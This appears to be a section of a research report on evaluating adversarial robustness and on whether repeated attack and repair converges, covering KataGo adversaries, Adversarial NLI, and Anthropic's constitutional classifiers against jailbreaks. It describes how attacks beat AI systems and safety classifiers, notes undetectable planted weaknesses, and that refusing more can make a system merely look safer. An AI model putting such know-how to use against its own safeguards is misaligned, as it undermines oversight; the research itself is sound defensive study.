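Accuracy above 0% under an attack with no limit on the size of the change is an especially clear sign that the attack is faulty, because the attacker can replace the picture with anything. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, one classifier kept 16% accuracy under a faulty attack of this kind.

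Evaluators can also plant a weakness and see whether their attack finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed retraining a classifier's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that misses these planted errors is too weak to trust on the original classifier. This test was available before the ensemble defence's designers made their claim. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the defence's original evaluation, the attack passed only 60% of the time.

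If a defence uses randomness, evaluators should average over many random draws when designing the attack and repeat the final measurement. They should also save the altered pictures and use a separate program to check that the changes are within the budget. Zhang and colleagues started doing this after the bug in their first version. The ensemble defence showed that gradients that look like recognisable objects are not enough evidence of robustness.

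Robustness under one norm guarantees little under another, so evaluators should also test other norms and changes such as rotation, and report how many pictures the model still classifies correctly under all of them. Suppose a model withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 70 of 100 pictures, ℓ2 attacks on 60 and rotations on 50. The average is 60%, but an attacker who can choose the method for each picture can fool the model on at least 50, and possibly on all 100, because the 30, 40 and 50 failures could together cover every picture. The same counting applies to several attacks under one norm.

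An evaluation that meets all these requirements still can't prove robustness, since a dishonest trainer can plant a weakness that no efficient test detects.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a new draft of its guide to attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea and three co-authors. It classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes open problems and ways to reduce or manage the damage from attacks. Comments are due by 18 December 2026. The draft's stated purpose is to provide a common language for future standards and practice guides, so it is a reference for people who write requirements rather than a test for classifiers.

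Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to. These obligations now start to apply in December 2027.

Article 15 doesn't set a norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A provider whose image classifier keeps 70% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 can't tell from the text whether that is "appropriate". Technical standards could settle this, but Talluri describes a study by Panfili and colleagues that compared Article 15 with machine learning terminology and identified legal challenges in writing them.

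## Whether repeated attack and repair converges

Article 15 calls for providers to respond to attacks as well as prevent them, which makes sense only if repairs help. Supporters of antifragility expect each repair to also make the system harder to beat with new attacks. Nobody has proved this for retrained neural networks, so the only way to test it is to attack, repair and attack again. Researchers have done this with Go programs, models that judge whether a sentence follows from a passage, and classifiers that guard language models.

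### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Recent versions need only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

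Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. An adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

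Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a second adversary, which found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo only because it blunders.

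These attacks differ from the adversarial examples discussed so far because the adversary plays legal moves that lead to unusual positions, and no norm or budget limits how unusual they can be. But Go is a good test of repair because it lacks several difficulties that image classifiers face. The rules decide who won, so nobody can argue that an attack changed the right answer. The attacker can choose only from legal moves. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well on average and playing well against an attacker.

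### Seventeen months of patches

KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the cyclic attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks against new adversaries. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won at 4,096 visits. It gives training compute in days on one V100 graphics card, including the compute used for any earlier adversary from which training started.

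| KataGo network | Adversarial training so far | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing | As a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 2,223 days | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 3,378 days | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 4,476 days | 13% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 75% | 3,671 days | 9% |

The first repair halved the adversary's win rate, but the later networks lost more often despite further adversarial training. There is no sign of steady progress, though this doesn't prove that KataGo became weaker, because the adversaries were trained in different ways. The adversary in the last row took 65% more computing than the one in the first, but KataGo's own training had nearly doubled, so the attack took slightly less computing relative to KataGo's training.

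The repairs worked much better against known attacks. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of the new adversaries. One used a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from recapturing. By May, this adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games. The win rate of the other, a cyclic adversary, fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the repair took effect faster than the original one. Yet Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to turn an older adversary into the adversary in the last row, which wins with a larger ring.

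### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developer devoted less than 1% of the training games to repairs, so a more determined effort might have done better. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it stayed resistant to earlier adversaries. But the adversary trained after the last repair won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

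Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the finished network, as an outsider would. The adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it searched with 4,096. The more successful one started from the original cyclic adversary and took 211 GPU-days of further training, compared with about 4,400 for the nine rounds of defence.

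Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to repair the network. The attacks also seemed to become harder to find. The round-one adversary had progressed to opponents using 1,024 visits after 238 GPU-days, while the round-five adversary had reached only 32 visits after 862.

But the adversary in round nine reached 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days, and it could beat every earlier version of the network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that some previous adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. If the experiment had stopped after round eight, when the adversary got no further than 16 visits, the network could have looked robust only because the attack was weak.

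The repairs also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original, undefended network won 66% of its games against the one produced by the nine rounds. Robustness in Go may not require this loss of skill.

All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all. The network seems to have learned to deal with each variation without learning what the variations have in common.

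A Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network was also vulnerable to attack. Tseng and colleagues trained it because convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might cause them to misjudge large groups. The transformer program reached top human level with enough search, but a retrained adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Training by self-play therefore remains a likely cause of the vulnerability, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter certain positions.

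Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, because each repair takes so little effort. To do this, researchers would need much faster ways to find attacks that really differ from one another.

### Three rounds of written attacks

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), one of the partial successes that Jin and Lee's *Position* cites, applied the same cycle to language. The model reads a short passage and a sentence, then decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely true, definitely false or neither. The researchers paid people to write sentences that the model would misjudge, and had other people check what the right answers were. As in Go, the attackers created new inputs instead of slightly changing existing ones.

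| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (Wikipedia passages only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences confirmed to have fooled the model | 18.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average time per confirmed failure | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 337 seconds |

Failures became rarer, but not only because of repair. For round 2, Nie and colleagues also switched from the language model BERT to a stronger one, RoBERTa, added other training data, and raised the limit on attempts from five to ten. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the type of model and the limit stayed the same. On Wikipedia passages, the failure rate fell by about a seventh and writers needed one more attempt on average, but the time per failure didn't increase. Round 3 also included news, fiction and other kinds of text, which brought its overall failure rate to 8.6%.

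Nie and colleagues also trained BERT on the data from successive rounds and tested it on sentences that had fooled the models in each round. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column shows accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary test set for the same task.

| Adversarial data added to training | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
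| Round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

BERT scored zero on the round 1 test because that test contains only sentences it got wrong. Training on a round's data clearly helped with that round's test, but helped much less with later ones. After two rounds of repair, BERT's accuracy on round 3 was only as good as guessing. That result understates the benefit of repair, because the writers in round 3 attacked a model already trained on the first two rounds, so sentences it had learned to handle were left out of the test. But even known kinds of failure remained common, unlike in Go, where repair nearly eliminated them.

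Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI whether or not its training included the adversarial data.

The kinds of failure did change. In a sample of sentences that fooled the model, the share involving numbers fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2, then to either 10% or 17% in round 3 (the paper gives both figures). Wordplay, synonyms and ordinary logical connections became more common. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes an expected pattern in which writers try many kinds of reasoning, then settle on whichever kinds the current model gets wrong most often.

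Some of the repairs carried over to tests that other researchers had written. The writers of the adversarial data had attacked numerical reasoning heavily, and adding their data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a separate set of numerical problems from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its accuracy on a set about negation stayed at about 62%.

### Twenty rounds compared with ordinary data

Three rounds may be too few to judge. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, using software built on Dynabench. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages. In each round, people wrote 550 sentences, which took about a day to collect and check. One group attacked a model retrained after every round, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without seeing any model.

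This resembles the experiment suggested earlier for measuring whether a system gains from being attacked. The test set was 1,000 sentences, minus a few ambiguous ones, that researchers had written without trying to fool a particular model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against its own successive versions made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. Attackers found it harder to fool as the rounds went on, while their success against a model that was not updated stayed roughly constant. The attack data contained more varied and complex sentences, which probably explains the gain. Each attack sentence cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged the attacks better value.

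The best of these models reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, although it had trained on about 700 sentences for each of the ten passages. Progress was levelling off by round 20. The training improved the model's performance on those passages, but on two outside test sets it did no better than it had before the first round.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found an even less favourable result in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. In a large study, they randomly assigned people to write questions either with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on varied test sets from other sources.

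### Why repair can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes when this kind of cycle should converge. If people find every error a model makes, and training always produces a model with no errors on its training data, then each new model avoids all the mistakes of the earlier ones. No two models are wrong about the same input, so a majority vote among three of them is always right.

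If each trained model still errs on a share ε of its training mix, a vote among the first three reduces the error to the order of ε². With ε at 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring constants and assuming that the initial data resemble the inputs of interest. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, further rounds do not improve on this order.

Repeated repair can fail because the model forgets earlier fixes. If every round's failures get equal weight, then after 20 rounds each set makes up less than 5% of the training mix. A model with 5% error could get one whole set wrong and still count as well trained. Giving some rounds more weight doesn't remove this worst case. A scheme that runs several cycles and combines their results can reach an error of order ε³, but it requires collecting far more data.

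Disputed labels make matters worse when some of them are wrong, because a model that answers correctly then appears to fail. The cycle keeps collecting these mislabelled inputs, so the training data contain more and more mistakes.

These are worst-case results, and Wallace and colleagues' model kept improving well after round three. But the theory assumes attackers who find every failure, which real attackers can't be relied on to do. Shirali and colleagues' simulations on two popular datasets also suggest that the limit can appear in practice.

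### Successive safeguards for language models

Companies also repair systems that are already in public use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses separate classifiers to check conversations for dangerous content. It trains them from a "constitution", a written description of what to allow and block, so it can adapt them to a new kind of danger by changing the description and retraining.

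This kind of repair can make a system look safer merely by making it refuse more often. False refusals and the computation required therefore matter as much as the number of attacks stopped.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that improved classifiers, trained to block dangerous questions about chemistry, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, they also stopped types of attack that the developers had kept out of training, which is some evidence of resistance to new attacks.

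The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a small linear classifier to monitor every exchange, followed by a larger classifier. This system refused 0.05% of real queries. It needed less computing than the other versions the developers compared, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per thousand attempts.

Determined testers have nevertheless kept finding failures in language-model safeguards, often within days of an update, according to Jin and Lee.

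The two refusal figures aren't directly comparable, because one is an increase over the unguarded model and the other is the share of queries that the system itself refused. All the results come from the developers. Still, lower cost, fewer refusals and fewer serious weaknesses are a better result than Tseng and colleagues got in Go, where repairing KataGo made it a weaker player. Much of the gain probably came from redesigning the system, though, so the results are weak evidence of what retraining on past failures alone would have achieved.

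### Rarer, costlier or merely different

Repairing a known attack was easy in Go and partly successful in the language experiments, but resistance to new attacks improved much less. Nine rounds of repair made the Go program KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched a lot, but new variations on the same attack still worked. In the language experiments, failures became rarer, took more attempts to find, and shifted to other kinds of reasoning. Anthropic's figures suggest that serious failures of its safeguards became rarer too.

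The language results may look better partly because the attackers were less persistent. A writer for Adversarial NLI made at most ten attempts, while an adversary in Go trained for hundreds of GPU-days. Lowering a model's failure rate slows a persistent attacker but may not stop one. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and a repair halves that rate, the attacker needs about two thousand attempts instead of one thousand.

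Defenders have to find an attack before they can repair the system against it. In Go, the repair took a small fraction of the computing needed to find the attack, so faster retraining would have saved very little. The defenders needed a wider range of attacks to train on, and ideally a network that could learn from one ring of stones how to handle all such rings.
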